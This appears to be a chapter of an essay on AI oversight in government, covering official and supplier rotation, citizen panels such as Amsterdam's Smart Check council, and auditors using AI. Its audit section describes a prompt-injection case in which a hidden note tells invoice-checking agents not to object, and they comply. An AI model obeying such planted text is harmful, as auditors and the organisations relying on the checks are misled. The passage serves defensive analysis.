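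The main drawback of rotation is lost expertise. If an official needs a year to learn where her agency's software goes wrong, she spends a third of a three-year term learning, but only a tenth of a ten-year one. Abbink adds that officials who move between jobs need broader training and may expect higher pay for it.

AI can make this loss worse. In an ordinary office, a newcomer can ask colleagues who do the same work by hand. If software does the work, the supplier's engineers may be the only people who remember why it behaves as it does. Suppose the director of a benefits office responds to a fraud scare by temporarily lowering the risk score that triggers an investigation from 80 to 60, but leaves the post before raising it again. Her successor sees a working system and has no reason to question the setting, so the office keeps investigating people it would previously have left alone.

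If the successor does have questions, she will probably ask the supplier, which can choose what to tell her. In the Chancellor Trap, officials keep their authority but rely on what others prepare for them. The trap is harder to escape when the system has been in place longer than anyone who supervises it.

Moving officials may also leave the agency's dependence on its supplier unchanged, which is the more important relationship. A new director inherits the same software, much as a new audit partner inherits the firm's standard methods. If the agency can't function without the product, the supplier can keep its influence without personal ties to the director.

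Agencies can reduce the knowledge lost through rotation. The EU requires an outgoing audit firm to give its successor a hand-over file and access to relevant information about the company. An outgoing official who supervised an AI system could leave a similar file recording the system's settings and the reasons for them, its known errors, the cases where staff overruled it and any disputes with the supplier. The dossiers that Caputo proposes for courts would also serve this purpose. If a six-member board had staggered six-year terms, only one member would leave each year, and the other five could tell the new member what had happened before.

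AI might also make rotation easier. A newcomer who can search every past decision and ask an AI assistant questions in plain language may learn in weeks what once took a year. This could be a large benefit if the records are complete and the agency controls them, but an assistant built by the supplier is an unreliable source of information about the supplier's mistakes.

### Rotating or duplicating suppliers

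An agency could set a date on which it must put its AI contract out to tender again. The supplier would then have less to gain from making itself hard to replace, provided the agency was able to switch. But a new model makes new mistakes, just as a new audit firm does, and staff who had learned to spot the old model's errors would have to start again. Two people with identical claims could also get different answers because one applied before the switch and the other after it. Before switching, the agency should at least run the new model on old cases and look into any results that differ from the originals.

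Running two models side by side avoids a sudden switch from one to the other. Under European company law, a company can keep its audit firm for up to 24 years if it appoints a second firm to audit alongside it. An agency could likewise have models from two suppliers assess each claim, and send the claims on which they disagree to a person.

Suppose two models each decide whether to approve or refuse the same 100,000 claims, and each gets 5% wrong. If their errors are independent, they disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of claims, so staff review 9,500. Both models are wrong about another 250, which nobody reviews. If the models share half their errors, perhaps because they learned from similar data, they disagree on only 5,000 claims but are both wrong about 2,500, ten times as many as before. An agency that sees few disagreements therefore can't assume that its models are accurate, and still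 needs to check a random sample of the claims on which they agree.

A cheaper arrangement is to send a random 5% of claims to a second supplier. This would catch few errors, but the agency would have a tested replacement and staff who knew how to use it. If the first supplier then raised its price or refused access to an auditor, the agency could credibly threaten to leave. The two suppliers would need to use different models. Because some companies resell other developers' models under their own names, the agency would have to require each supplier to disclose which model it runs and report any change.

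## Participatory bodies: who sits on them and what they can decide

Auditors, ombudsmen and rotating officials are nearly all professionals. Participatory bodies give some of the work of oversight to benefit recipients, employees and other citizens. These people may notice harm that a professional would miss, and they have less reason to protect the institution. They also tend to know less about the technology and have less time for it.

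### Four design choices

What a participatory body can achieve depends largely on who picks its members, who sets its agenda, what information it may see and whether anyone has to follow its decisions.

| Form | How people become members | Who usually sets the agenda | What members usually see | Usual power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open public meeting | They turn up | The institution | A presentation | None |
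| Advisory council | The institution or interest groups choose them | The institution, sometimes the council too | Papers the institution supplies | Advice |
| Citizens' assembly | Organisers draw lots | Whoever commissions it | Evidence from invited experts | Usually advice |
| German works council | Employees elect them | Employer and council | Whatever the law entitles them to | A veto on some matters |
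| Company consultation | The company samples the public | The company | Questions and example answers | Advice |

An open invitation is the simplest way to find members, but Cosmos Institute's *When Decentralization Fails*, a critique of community-run AI governance, argues that the people who accept are usually activists, academics and professionals. Choosing members by lottery helps make the body more representative. Suppose organisers write to 10,000 households, 400 people volunteer, and the organisers draw 50 of them to match the population by age, sex and income. The 50 will resemble the population in those ways, but they all come from the 4% who volunteered, and volunteers probably care more about politics than their neighbours do.

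A participatory body's agenda can determine the outcome before its members meet. If a city asks a panel how its software should select benefit claims for investigation, the panel has no obvious opportunity to say that the software should not exist. *Beyond Participatory AI* (Maas and Moreno Inglés, 2024) notes that people invited to help design an AI system often have no option to refuse it.

For binding power, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale of six Democracy Levels, inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars. If a city wanted rules for its benefits software, the levels would work like this:

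- **L0:** The city writes the rules itself.
- **L1:** A panel recommends rules, and the city interprets the advice as it likes.
- **L2:** The panel writes rules that take effect unless the city changes or vetoes them through a procedure fixed in advance.
- **L3:** The city has to apply the panel's rules, as long as they are feasible and within the panel's remit.
- **L4:** A binding panel meets automatically under conditions the city has already accepted, such as any plan to buy a new model.
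- **L5:** Citizens' bodies also decide when and how such panels meet, and check one another.

The step from L1 to L2 is larger than it looks because a city that does nothing at L2 adopts the panel's rules, rather than ignoring the panel as it would at L1.

A high level does not make a body democratic. Ovadya and colleagues put Meta's Oversight Board at L4 for its rulings on individual posts, although it was not designed to represent Meta's users. They also warn against giving binding power to a panel that is badly informed or easy to manipulate.

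### Roads in Java and clinics in Uganda

The most careful tests of whether ordinary people can check an institution did not involve AI. Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages in Java, Indonesia, that were about to build roads with public money. The government normally audited about 4% of such projects. Olken arranged for a random group of villages to be told in advance that they would be audited. In other randomly chosen villages, organisers sent hundreds of invitations to the meetings where project leaders accounted for the money, and in some of these villages they also handed out anonymous comment forms. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate their actual cost, which Olken compared with the spending each village had reported.

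The certainty of an audit cut the missing money by about eight percentage points, from about 28% of spending. The invitations brought more people to the meetings but barely changed the total that disappeared. Villagers did reduce theft from wages, but most of the budget went on materials such as gravel. A labourer who is underpaid knows it and wants the rest, whereas a missing lorryload of gravel costs each villager very little, and each can hope that somebody else will complain. The comment forms worked better when schoolchildren took them home than when neighbourhood heads handed them out, probably because the heads could favour people who would not criticise the project.

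Expecting an audit also led villages to give more of the jobs to project leaders' relatives, which is harder for an auditor to object to than missing gravel.

AI systems can cause both kinds of harm. Someone whose benefits stop by mistake is like the underpaid labourer. If a model scores 100,000 people slightly too high, the error is more like the missing gravel, and a public meeting is unlikely to uncover it.

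Björkman and Svensson (2009), in *Power to the People*, reported much better results from a trial involving 50 rural clinics in Uganda. In a random half of the communities, local organisations gave residents a report card on their clinic, then held meetings with residents and staff, first separately and then together, to agree on improvements and on how residents would monitor them. A year later, clinics in these communities were treating about 20% more outpatients than the others, and deaths among children under five were about a third lower.

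Raffler, Posner and Parkerson (2019), in *The Weakness of Bottom-Up Accountability*, tested a very similar programme at 376 Ugandan clinics and surveyed more than 14,000 households. Patients' treatment and satisfaction improved modestly. The researchers found no effect on how many people used the clinics, on people's health or on how closely residents monitored staff.

Chance may explain part of the difference. Child deaths are rare and vary from place to place, so with only 25 clinics in each group, a few bad months in a handful of villages can shift the average. Uganda's child death rate had also roughly halved in the ten years to 2016, which left the later programme less to improve.

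Residents who learned that their clinic was performing badly mostly did not press its staff any harder, and this probably matters more than either explanation. They had little leverage because they could not dismiss a nurse or withhold her pay. By contrast, an auditor's findings could lead to prosecution in Java and in Brazil's audit lottery. The larger Ugandan study deserves more weight, and it suggests that information alone does not get people to act as overseers.

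### Benefit recipients in Amsterdam

In 2019 Amsterdam began to design Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Caseworkers already made this choice, and more than half of the resulting investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, catch more errors and save €2.4 million a year. It consulted its data protection officer, Deloitte and others, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that all of them approved.

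Amsterdam's Participation Council had up to 15 members, including benefit recipients and advocates, and could advise the city whether or not the city had asked. Officials presented a model to detect fraud in benefit applications to the council in autumn 2021 and held two more meetings. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Among 1,000 applicants, the city would analyse the personal data of about 970 honest people to look for 30 others. Openresearch Amsterdam, the city's research platform, adds that the council objected to the use of year of birth as a risk factor and to the lack of democratic control.

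Officials removed age and other variables that might cause bias, and went ahead with the rest. The city chose which parts of the advice to accept, which is L1 on the scale of Ovadya and colleagues. The project's manager, Paul de Koning, doubted that the council would ever have approved, because feelings about the benefits system were too strong. If he was right, its refusal was little evidence about this particular model, just as a positive report is little evidence if the auditor always gives one. But one member, Anke van der Vliet, recalled that the council had a reasonable question, which was whether the model was to her advantage or disadvantage.

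#### Which errors count as unfair

The answer depends partly on how one measures fairness. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the city's original model:

| | Applicants without Dutch citizenship | Dutch citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group the model flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Share of the whole group it flagged wrongly | 17.7% | 13.7% |
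| Share of its flags that were wrong | 33.3% | 39.6% |

The model was unfair to foreign applicants on one measure, because they were more likely to face a needless investigation, and unfair to Dutch citizens on another, because a flag against them was more likely to be a mistake. The city chose to equalise the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. Lighthouse Reports points out that closing this gap can widen another when the groups differ in how often their applications need investigation.

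Calculation cannot determine which gap matters most. Benefit recipients can contribute as much to that choice as data scientists can, and elected politicians have a claim to make it. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, complained that politicians were merely "being informed". They learned about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to begin.

#### The pilot and what followed

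Engineers reweighted the training data until the model wrongly flagged Western and non-Western applicants about equally often. But when the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through it in 2023, the bias reversed. The model wrongly flagged Dutch citizens more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men.

Accounts of the model's accuracy conflict. According to Openresearch Amsterdam, it seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false alarms. Lighthouse Reports found that it mainly led to more investigations, which were about as likely as before to find a problem. The journalists published their data and code, while the city's summary gives no figures, so their version is easier to trust.

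In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman in charge of social affairs, stopped the project because the city could not rule out discrimination. The Participation Council had asked for this 20 months earlier. The city estimated that by the time it stopped the project, it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on Deloitte. Stopping the model did not end the bias, since the city's own tests had shown that caseworkers wrongly flagged women and Dutch citizens more often. Van der Vliet said the council had always considered the old process discriminatory too.

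People outside Amsterdam's council share this distrust. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* describes research in which a hypothetical right of appeal raised benefit recipients' trust in AI only slightly.

The city discontinued the Participation Council in 2024. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Verordening op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), the by-law for its successor, strengthens members' rights in some ways. The city executive must give them adequate and timely information, and must expressly weigh their advice if it arrives by the deadline, normally six weeks. But the executive appoints the members and the chair, and nobody who sat on the old council may join the new one. The stated reason is to give other people a turn, but the rule also excludes the members who argued with the city over Smart Check. An amendment, Gemeente Amsterdam's *Wijzigingsbesluit verordening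 op de Adviesraad Participatiewet Amsterdam* (2025), guarantees benefit recipients and their organisations six of up to twelve seats.

### New York's task force

Amsterdam's council knew which system it was judging, but a task force of experts in New York spent a year and a half examining the city's automated systems without ever getting a list of them.

In August 2017 James Vacca, a city council member, introduced a bill that would have made agencies publish the source code of software they used to target services, impose penalties or police the city, and would have let the public test that software. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019) records that the council dropped the source-code requirement four days before it passed the bill, and added a task force to study the subject.

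The New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force had 18 months to recommend, among other things, how people could get an explanation of an automated decision and how the city could tell whether a system harmed some groups more than others. The mayor appointed several leading researchers, but all three chairs were city officials, and the police and five other agencies had seats. The task force acknowledged in its 2019 report that the city did not have to follow its recommendations or disclose anything that would reveal a company's proprietary information.

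Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas, two members of the task force, told the New York City Council in April 2019 that the city had not identified a single system to the task force, despite numerous requests (*Testimony of Julia Stoyanovich and Solon Barocas before New York City Council*, 2019). Officials cited privacy and security, then suggested the day before the hearing that they might provide two examples at some point. The task force had also designed a form for agencies to describe each system, but the city made it drop the idea without clearly explaining why.

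Members received briefings on procurement, privacy and human rights law. From these they could learn how the city buys software, but not how any particular program assigns school places or inspections. Stoyanovich and Barocas asked the city council to give the task force legal authority to demand information if the city kept refusing to provide it. Agencies kept withholding even a basic list, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a 'Dangerous Precedent' on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019).

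The members did not control their agenda either. According to an account published by BetaNYC, a civic technology group, the city often gave them agenda items it had already planned, so they commented on a process they were supposed to lead. Cahn (2020) adds that they met in private and never agreed on a definition of an automated decision system.

The definition was difficult because the law covered any computerised algorithm that helped someone make a decision, which could include an ordinary spreadsheet. But a narrower definition might miss important tools. MuckRock's *With task force finished, New York City looks to next steps* points out that an Excel formula can change someone's life if an agency uses it to decide who qualifies for benefits. A list of actual systems would have let members argue about particular cases.

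The task force gathered more than 400 recommendations from members, experts and the public. Its report, published in November 2019, called for a central structure to manage these systems, more public discussion and formal procedures. The mayor created the post of algorithms officer on the same day. Meredith Whittaker, a former member, said that the report "could have been written without a task force convened" (quoted in WNYC's *New York City Created A Task Force* (2019)). Her criticism was fair, because the report's advice was general enough to suit almost any large city.

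### Oakland and the German works councils

Oakland, California, consults a citizens' panel before it buys surveillance technology. The city set up the panel, called the Privacy Advisory Commission, in 2016 after protests against a planned surveillance centre. The mayor and the eight city council members each nominate one of the nine commissioners. Under a 2018 ordinance, a department that wants new surveillance technology must write a policy for its use and a report on its likely effects, and take both to the commission before asking the city council for approval. The department must then report every year on how it has used the technology.

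The commission only advises, so Oakland formally ranks no higher on the Democracy Levels than Amsterdam. If the commission makes no recommendation within 90 days, the department can go to the city council without one. But the department cannot withhold a system's name and purpose the way New York's agencies did, because the council needs that information to approve the purchase. Residents can also sue over violations of the ordinance. With the commission's support, the council banned city departments from using facial recognition in 2019 and predictive policing software in 2021. The ordinance covers only surveillance, so a model that ranked benefit claims might not be covered.

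German employees have firmer rights over AI at work. In a private workplace with at least five permanent employees, staff can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance, which includes many AI tools that log each user's activity. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation board with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair decides.

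Under rules Parliament added in 2021, employers must inform the works council when they plan to use AI in work processes. When a council has to assess an AI system, the law treats an outside expert as necessary, and the employer pays. The council therefore has the information and expertise that New York's task force and many other overseers lack.

Suppose a delivery company wants software that ranks its drivers by speed and expects it to save €20,000 a month. If negotiations could last six months, a quick agreement is worth €120,000, so the company has good reason to accept a condition such as a ban on using the rankings in dismissals. This arrangement comes close to L4 on Ovadya and colleagues' scale because the employer's plan triggers the process automatically, although the employer and employees share the decision.

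Works councils' rights have gaps. In 2024 a labour court in Hamburg ruled that a works council had no veto when an employer let staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what staff did in those accounts. Many workplaces have no council. Works councils represent only employees, so customers and rejected job applicants need other protection.

### Public input at AI companies

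AI companies have mostly consulted the public by survey. In 2023 Anthropic was training its Claude models with a "constitution", a list of written principles that a model used to judge and revise its own answers. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose principles and vote on other people's. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. Researchers kept the statements with broad support, merged duplicates, reworded what remained as principles and used these to train an experimental model.

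About half of the public's ideas overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for people with disabilities. In Anthropic's tests, the model trained on the public principles was less biased than one trained on the company's, and about as good at language and mathematics. This suggests that public input need not make a model less capable. But participants each voted on only a few dozen statements and did not meet to discuss them, so the exercise was closer to an opinion poll than to a citizens' assembly.

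Anthropic kept the final say over the public's clauses, and Ovadya and colleagues report that it used only one of them to train a released model. They rate the exercise as a move from L0 to L1. The exercise could have reached L2 if Anthropic had fixed its criteria for accepting or rejecting principles beforehand, and a binding promise to adopt them would have made it L3. They also put Meta's Community Forums, which consult representative groups about AI, at L1.

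In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to design ways for the public to help set rules for AI. In 2025, it asked more than 1,000 people from different countries to judge how its models should answer difficult requests, and compared their views with its Model Spec, the document that describes how the models should behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document. Where they disagreed, OpenAI made some changes and declined or postponed others. The company chose the questions and decided which disagreements mattered, so this too was L1. A change to the document does not prove that a model behaves differently, and outsiders would need to test the model before and after the change to find out.

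Companies have some reason to go further. Ovadya and colleagues argue that sharing power over a few critical decisions would burden a company less than reacting to new regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. This argument may persuade a company that expects regulation, but is less likely to persuade one that can get most of the credit by running a survey, a practice critics call participation-washing.

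Abiri (2024) argues in *Public Constitutional AI* that even a better constitution written by a private company would leave two problems. People could read the principles but not see how a model reached a particular answer, and no political community would have agreed to be bound by them. Abiri proposes that citizens draft a constitution through hearings, assemblies and online consultations. Developers would then have to train every frontier model used in the country on it, or at least have strong incentives to.

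This would take the decision away from the company, but only if the training works as developers describe, which Abiri explicitly assumes. A public constitution would also have to be much more specific than most constitutions, because a clause requiring a model to be fair would leave the company to choose between the fairness measures that gave opposite results in Amsterdam.

### Whether to democratise AI

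Fung and Wright (2003), in *Countervailing Power in Empowered Participatory Governance*, argue that participation usually fails unless the weaker side has organised power of its own. An institution that invites people to solve a problem together already has the staff and the data, and can often act alone if the talks fail. People without an organisation cannot make it listen. The AI cases fit this view. New York's researchers had expertise but could not make an agency hand over a list, whereas a German works council has the backing of labour law and often of a union.

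Fung and Wright add that groups good at fighting an institution may be bad at working with one. Protests and lawsuits require different skills from negotiating technical details, and a group's supporters may distrust leaders who compromise. Amsterdam's Participation Council stopped taking part after six months. Leaving kept the council's opposition clear, but the city then chose a fairness measure and ran the pilot without the council's further advice.

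Organised groups can also speak for people who never chose them. Cosmos Institute objects that supporters of community control have no way to stop an organised minority from taking over, and cannot say which community counts when a system affects several. It prefers to rely on professional bodies, universities and insurers. For example, a medical licensing board could refuse to certify practices that used AI tools its members considered unsafe. The board has expertise and doesn't depend on the AI company for money, so it could be a strong check on how hospitals use AI. But doctors and patients sometimes want different things, and a profession may call a tool unsafe because it threatens its members' jobs.

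#### Himmelreich and the replies

In *Against "Democratizing AI"*, Himmelreich (2022) doubts that AI calls for wider participation. Participation takes time and money and can lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Maas and Moreno Inglés summarise three that Himmelreich considers: that an institution coerces people, that it pervades their lives, or that it draws them into a shared system of cooperation. Himmelreich argues that AI adds none of these. When software helps an agency to stop someone's benefits, the coercion comes from the state, which could stop them before it had the software. Himmelreich wants public deliberation about how to govern AI, but rejects the idea that more participation is always better.

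Maas and Moreno Inglés reply that people can no longer opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts have built their work around it. They also argue that no one can separate a system's effects from those of the society around it, because designers build values into the system. Amsterdam's choice between measures of fairness is a good example. Their use of the word "coercion" is less convincing, because people cannot opt out of electricity or accounting standards either, and few would want a citizens' assembly to manage those.

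Ovadya and colleagues offer a more practical test. They see a stronger case for sharing power when a decision burdens or benefits outsiders who can't reasonably avoid its effects, and when those effects are large enough to justify the expense. A model that selects benefit claimants for investigation meets these conditions, unlike a spelling checker.

Benefit recipients themselves give Himmelreich's argument some support. Van der Vliet and other advocates in Amsterdam said the city should have paid more attention to the rising cost of living, the endless paperwork and officials' distrust of claimants. A panel confined to AI could not have dealt with any of these problems, and the city might have used its time better by asking claimants about the whole benefits system.

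Maas and Moreno Inglés accept part of the criticism. They think much participation in AI design is superficial and want to give it legal backing, which they call "participation teeth". They also suggest external audits and different forms of ownership, because stakeholders who help design a product still have little power over the company that owns it.

#### A separate control branch

Bogiatzis-Gibbons's *Beyond Individual Accountability* describes institutions that could have such legal power. The Chinese statesman Sun Yat-sen wanted a "control" branch of government alongside the executive, the legislature and the courts. Taiwan's version, the Control Yuan, can impeach or censure officials, carry out audits and require corrections. A similar body for AI could halt a government AI system, limit where officials use it or order changes to it.

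Agencies would need specific legal permission to use predictive technology, rather than buying it like ordinary office software. They would also have to tell the public that each system exists and what it is for. Bogiatzis-Gibbons accepts that few countries will rewrite their constitutions for this. An independent agency could do the job instead, if the legislature appointed its board and could remove members only for good cause.

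The control branch would deal with government, while citizens' assemblies would also set binding rules for private companies. One assembly would decide the broad purposes for which anyone may use AI, and other bodies would make rules for particular fields. A body for elderly care, for instance, might include older people, carers, care-home staff and managers, and perhaps the companies that sell AI tools to them. Members would decide which values a system should follow, but would not have to choose technical settings. They would either get help from a secretariat of experts or question experts who disagree with one another.

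Bogiatzis-Gibbons recognises that this would be expensive and that people would dispute who counts as affected. The main assembly would therefore meet only at intervals, partly to avoid competing with parliament. Countries might also set conflicting rules for the same model. International forums could press them to compromise but probably could not force them to.

Combining an assembly with a control body would make up for some weaknesses of each. In Amsterdam, an assembly could have decided which kind of wrongful investigation the city should try hardest to avoid, and a control body could have demanded the pilot's data and stopped the model when the bias returned. Nobody has tried this combination on AI, and the control body might still take sides. Sun did not trust a legislature with the power to censure officials because he thought it would overuse that power against a president from another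 party and might never use it against one from its own. A board appointed by the legislature could have the same fault. Sun proposed that voters elect the control branch instead. Taiwan has not kept that feature, and elected members would probably come from the same parties anyway.

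## When the overseers use AI themselves

A control branch or a citizens' assembly would need people to read what agencies hand over, and most overseers have too few. The European Ombudsman's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists 75 posts in an office that received 3,490 complaints that year. AI can do much of the reading, but overseers who rely on it may miss the same things as the institutions they check. Everyone else can also use AI to send overseers more to read.

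### Reading every file

Suppose an audit office wants to check 100,000 benefit decisions, 100 of which contain a serious fault, and its staff have time to read 300. A random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of containing none of the faulty decisions. An AI system could read all 100,000. If it caught 80 of the 100 faults and also wrongly flagged 1% of the sound decisions, it would flag 1,079 files, most of them false alarms. If staff read a random 300 of the flagged files, they would find about 22 faulty decisions on average, compared with 0.3 in a random sample of all the decisions.

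Legislatures, courts and journalists could gain as much from AI as the institutions they oversee. If an agency sends a committee 40,000 pages the week before a hearing, one person reading a page every two minutes would need about 33 working weeks to finish. AI can search the pages overnight, which makes it harder for the agency to hide an awkward memo in a large disclosure. An ombudsman could also use AI to spot that a few scattered complaints involve the same software.

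AI can only search the records an overseer has. For example, it would not have found the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt, because the department never gave that advice to the Ombudsman.

### What overseers already do with AI

Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, whose office investigated both Robodebt and the aged-care tool, uses AI to summarise complaints. Staff use the summaries to pass each complaint to the right team and to decide which are most urgent. AI also fills in complaint forms from letters and emails, and an officer confirms the entries. The office bars staff from using AI to make decisions under its legislation or to write to complainants.

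The office never uses the summaries to decide what to do about a complaint, but it does use them to order the queue. Someone might write eight pages about a late letter and mention on the sixth that she has had no money for food for three weeks. If the summary leaves this out, her complaint may wait behind less urgent ones. Controlling what decision-makers see can also bring influence, as it did for the eunuchs who carried documents between the Tang emperors and their officials.

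The European Ombudsman doesn't let AI prioritise complaints or judge whether they are admissible. As of December 2025, staff could use it to summarise large documents, research the law and edit drafts, including drafts of decisions, but had to check everything it produced. The main tool, GPT@EC, belongs to the European Commission, which the office often investigates. An agreement bars Commission staff from reading the office's material without permission. The system encrypts what staff type and keeps it for 90 days, according to the office's data protection record, *Use of the GPT@EC from the European Commission in the EO Office* (2025). These precautions are sensible, but the office depends on the Commission to honour them.

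*The Code of Good Practice for Ombudsmen Institutions* (2026), which the European Ombudsman published in October, covers how ombudsman offices should use technology, including AI. It is part of a report for the 30th anniversary of the European Network of Ombudsmen, according to The Brussels Times' *Europe’s ombudsmen mark 30 years with focus on tech, climate, rights* (2026). The network is an informal group of more than 95 offices, so each office will probably decide how closely to follow the code.

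Private auditors have started using AI agents to test whole sets of records instead of samples, as Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026) note in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* They report that Britain's audit regulator reviewed the six largest audit firms in 2025 and found that none formally monitored how automated tools affected the quality of its audits, and that only one had any indicators for this.

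### When auditor and auditee share a model

An auditor is most useful for finding faults that the organisation has missed. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a company whose AI agent checks invoices. Someone hides an instruction in a supplier's note telling any AI that reads it not to object, and the agent complies. If the company's internal auditors recheck the invoices with a second agent built on the same model, that agent will probably follow the instruction too.

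Let p be the chance that each agent misses a fault, and let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the agents always miss the same faults. Then

P(both miss) = p² + r·p(1 − p)

If the company's agent and the auditors' agent each miss 20% of faults, the company's agent misses 200 out of 1,000. The auditors' agent catches 160 of those 200 if the two agents' misses are uncorrelated (r = 0), 80 if r = 0.5 and none if r = 1.

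More auditors of the same kind don't help much. If n auditors have misses that correlate at r, the number of independent auditors they are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

At r = 0.5, three auditors are worth 1.5 independent ones, nine are worth 1.8, and no number of them is worth more than two.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how strongly errors were correlated among nine AI models from seven companies. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine models equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. A majority vote of the nine was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong about one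 time in eleven.

Judging sentences is very different from auditing, and some of the "errors" were probably reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. But models also make correlated errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of three companies' models correlated at 0.77 on average over 568 questions, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a typical forecasting crowd. By the same formula, the three models are equivalent to 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people are equivalent to between 1.9 and 2.5.

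Separate teams of people can also share blind spots. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a 1986 experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 programs written independently to the same specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. Some cases are hard enough that everyone tends to get them wrong.

### Whether another company's model helps

An auditor could use a model from a different company than the one that made the auditee's model, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models from the same developer make more similar errors. But it also found that errors are more similar among more accurate models, so the best models from two companies may still share many mistakes.

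Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend and also found that AI judges favour models similar to themselves. When a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked answers without an answer key, it passed 71% of those from a small Qwen model and 67% of those from one of Meta's Llama models, even though the small Qwen model had scored lower on multiple-choice versions of the questions (41%, against 51% for the Llama model). An auditee whose system resembles the auditor's model might be marked just as generously.

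Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested how much it helps to pair models from different families. They paired up 15 open-weight models and used simple classifiers to read each model's verdict on true-or-false claims from its internal activity. Errors correlated at 0.36 between models from the same family and at 0.26 between models from different families. But both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims in different-family pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, different-family pairs did slightly worse than same-family pairs. They conclude that an auditor's own error rate matters more than its family.

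They also propose a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An auditor could ask two models whether a claimant's income was above the limit and, separately, whether it was within the limit. If both models answer yes to both questions, they share an error, whatever the claimant's income is. The method fails when both models consistently choose the wrong answer. In tests on the models' written answers, it exposed between 30% and 78% of the shared errors.

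### Three grades of independence

Professional codes treat an auditor as either independent or not. Ghanem and Al-Bander would instead grade each audit that involves AI agents from 0 to 3 on three questions:

| Question | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who controls the auditor? | The audited system or its operators | The same organisation, through a second team | An outside firm that the auditee pays | A body that a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays |
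| Which components do the auditor and auditee share? | The same model, tools and hosting | Some tools or hosting, with a different version of the model | At most a cloud provider | No AI components; key checks follow fixed rules that anyone can rerun |
| Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed? | The audited system itself | Its operator or AI provider | The provider, but only before the record was sealed | Only someone who broke into the secure hardware |

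The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades, because one weakness is enough to produce a good report that the auditee doesn't deserve. For example, an audit would get a 0 overall if the auditor used the auditee's own model to read the auditee's account of itself, even if a regulator appointed and paid the auditor. If a company won't disclose which model it uses, the second grade can't exceed 1. New York's law on hiring software defines independence only by the first question.

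The European Ombudsman's office would do well on the first question, because the Commission neither appoints nor pays the Ombudsman. It would do worse on the second, because the Commission's staff can also use GPT@EC. Sharing the tool hardly matters when the office uses it to tidy a letter, but it would matter if the Ombudsman's staff used it to check a file summary that a Commission official had produced with it.

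Ghanem and Al-Bander calculate that internal auditors who used the same model family as the system they audited, and relied on the AI provider's logs, would report 5.9% of the faults they could in principle see. An outside firm with a different model and tamper-evident records would report at least 77.3%. These percentages come from a mathematical model with assumed values, such as a 60% chance that an internal team reports what it finds, and nobody has measured them in real audits. Under other plausible values, the 5.9% figure ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation also leaves out anything the human auditors find on their own.

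It may overstate the benefit of changing suppliers. Its assumptions imply that misses correlate at about 0.68 between versions of one model and 0.44 between models from different families. Gorbett and colleagues measured lower correlations and a smaller gap between the two, although on much simpler tasks.

Ranking auditors by their weakest grade is also crude. It puts an outside firm with three 2s above an internal team with grades of 1, 3 and 3, although in the mathematical model the team catches 51.6% of the hardest type of fault and the firm catches 45.8%. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want auditors to publish all three grades. They also want auditors to publish how often their tools raise false alarms, because a tool that flags everything will catch every fault.

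Auditors need to check separately whether records are complete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a register of web pages in which 74 readings stopped exactly at the software's size limit. Nobody had tampered with these records, but they probably covered only part of each page. An auditor should state what a record leaves out, much as Niu's list of excluded documents would.

### Access to strong models

The only model listed in the record of the European Ombudsman's pilot is GPT-4o, the same 2024 model that the Home Office uses in asylum cases. Overseers often can't use the newest models, because they can't send confidential files to whichever company has the best one at the time. A company under investigation can use the latest model to prepare its defence. An overseer with the equipment and staff could keep its files confidential by running an open-weight model on its own computers.

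A weaker model can be the better auditor if its mistakes differ more from those of the auditee's system. For example, if the auditee's system and a strong auditor each miss 10% of faults, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, then 5.5% of faults get past both. A weaker auditor might miss 30% of faults, but with a correlation of only 0.1. The version of the formula for unequal error rates then gives 4.4% of faults missed by both. If the strong auditor's correlation were 0.3, the figure for it would be 3.7%, and it would be the better choice. An overseer can find out which case applies by planting known faults in old files and counting how many each model misses.

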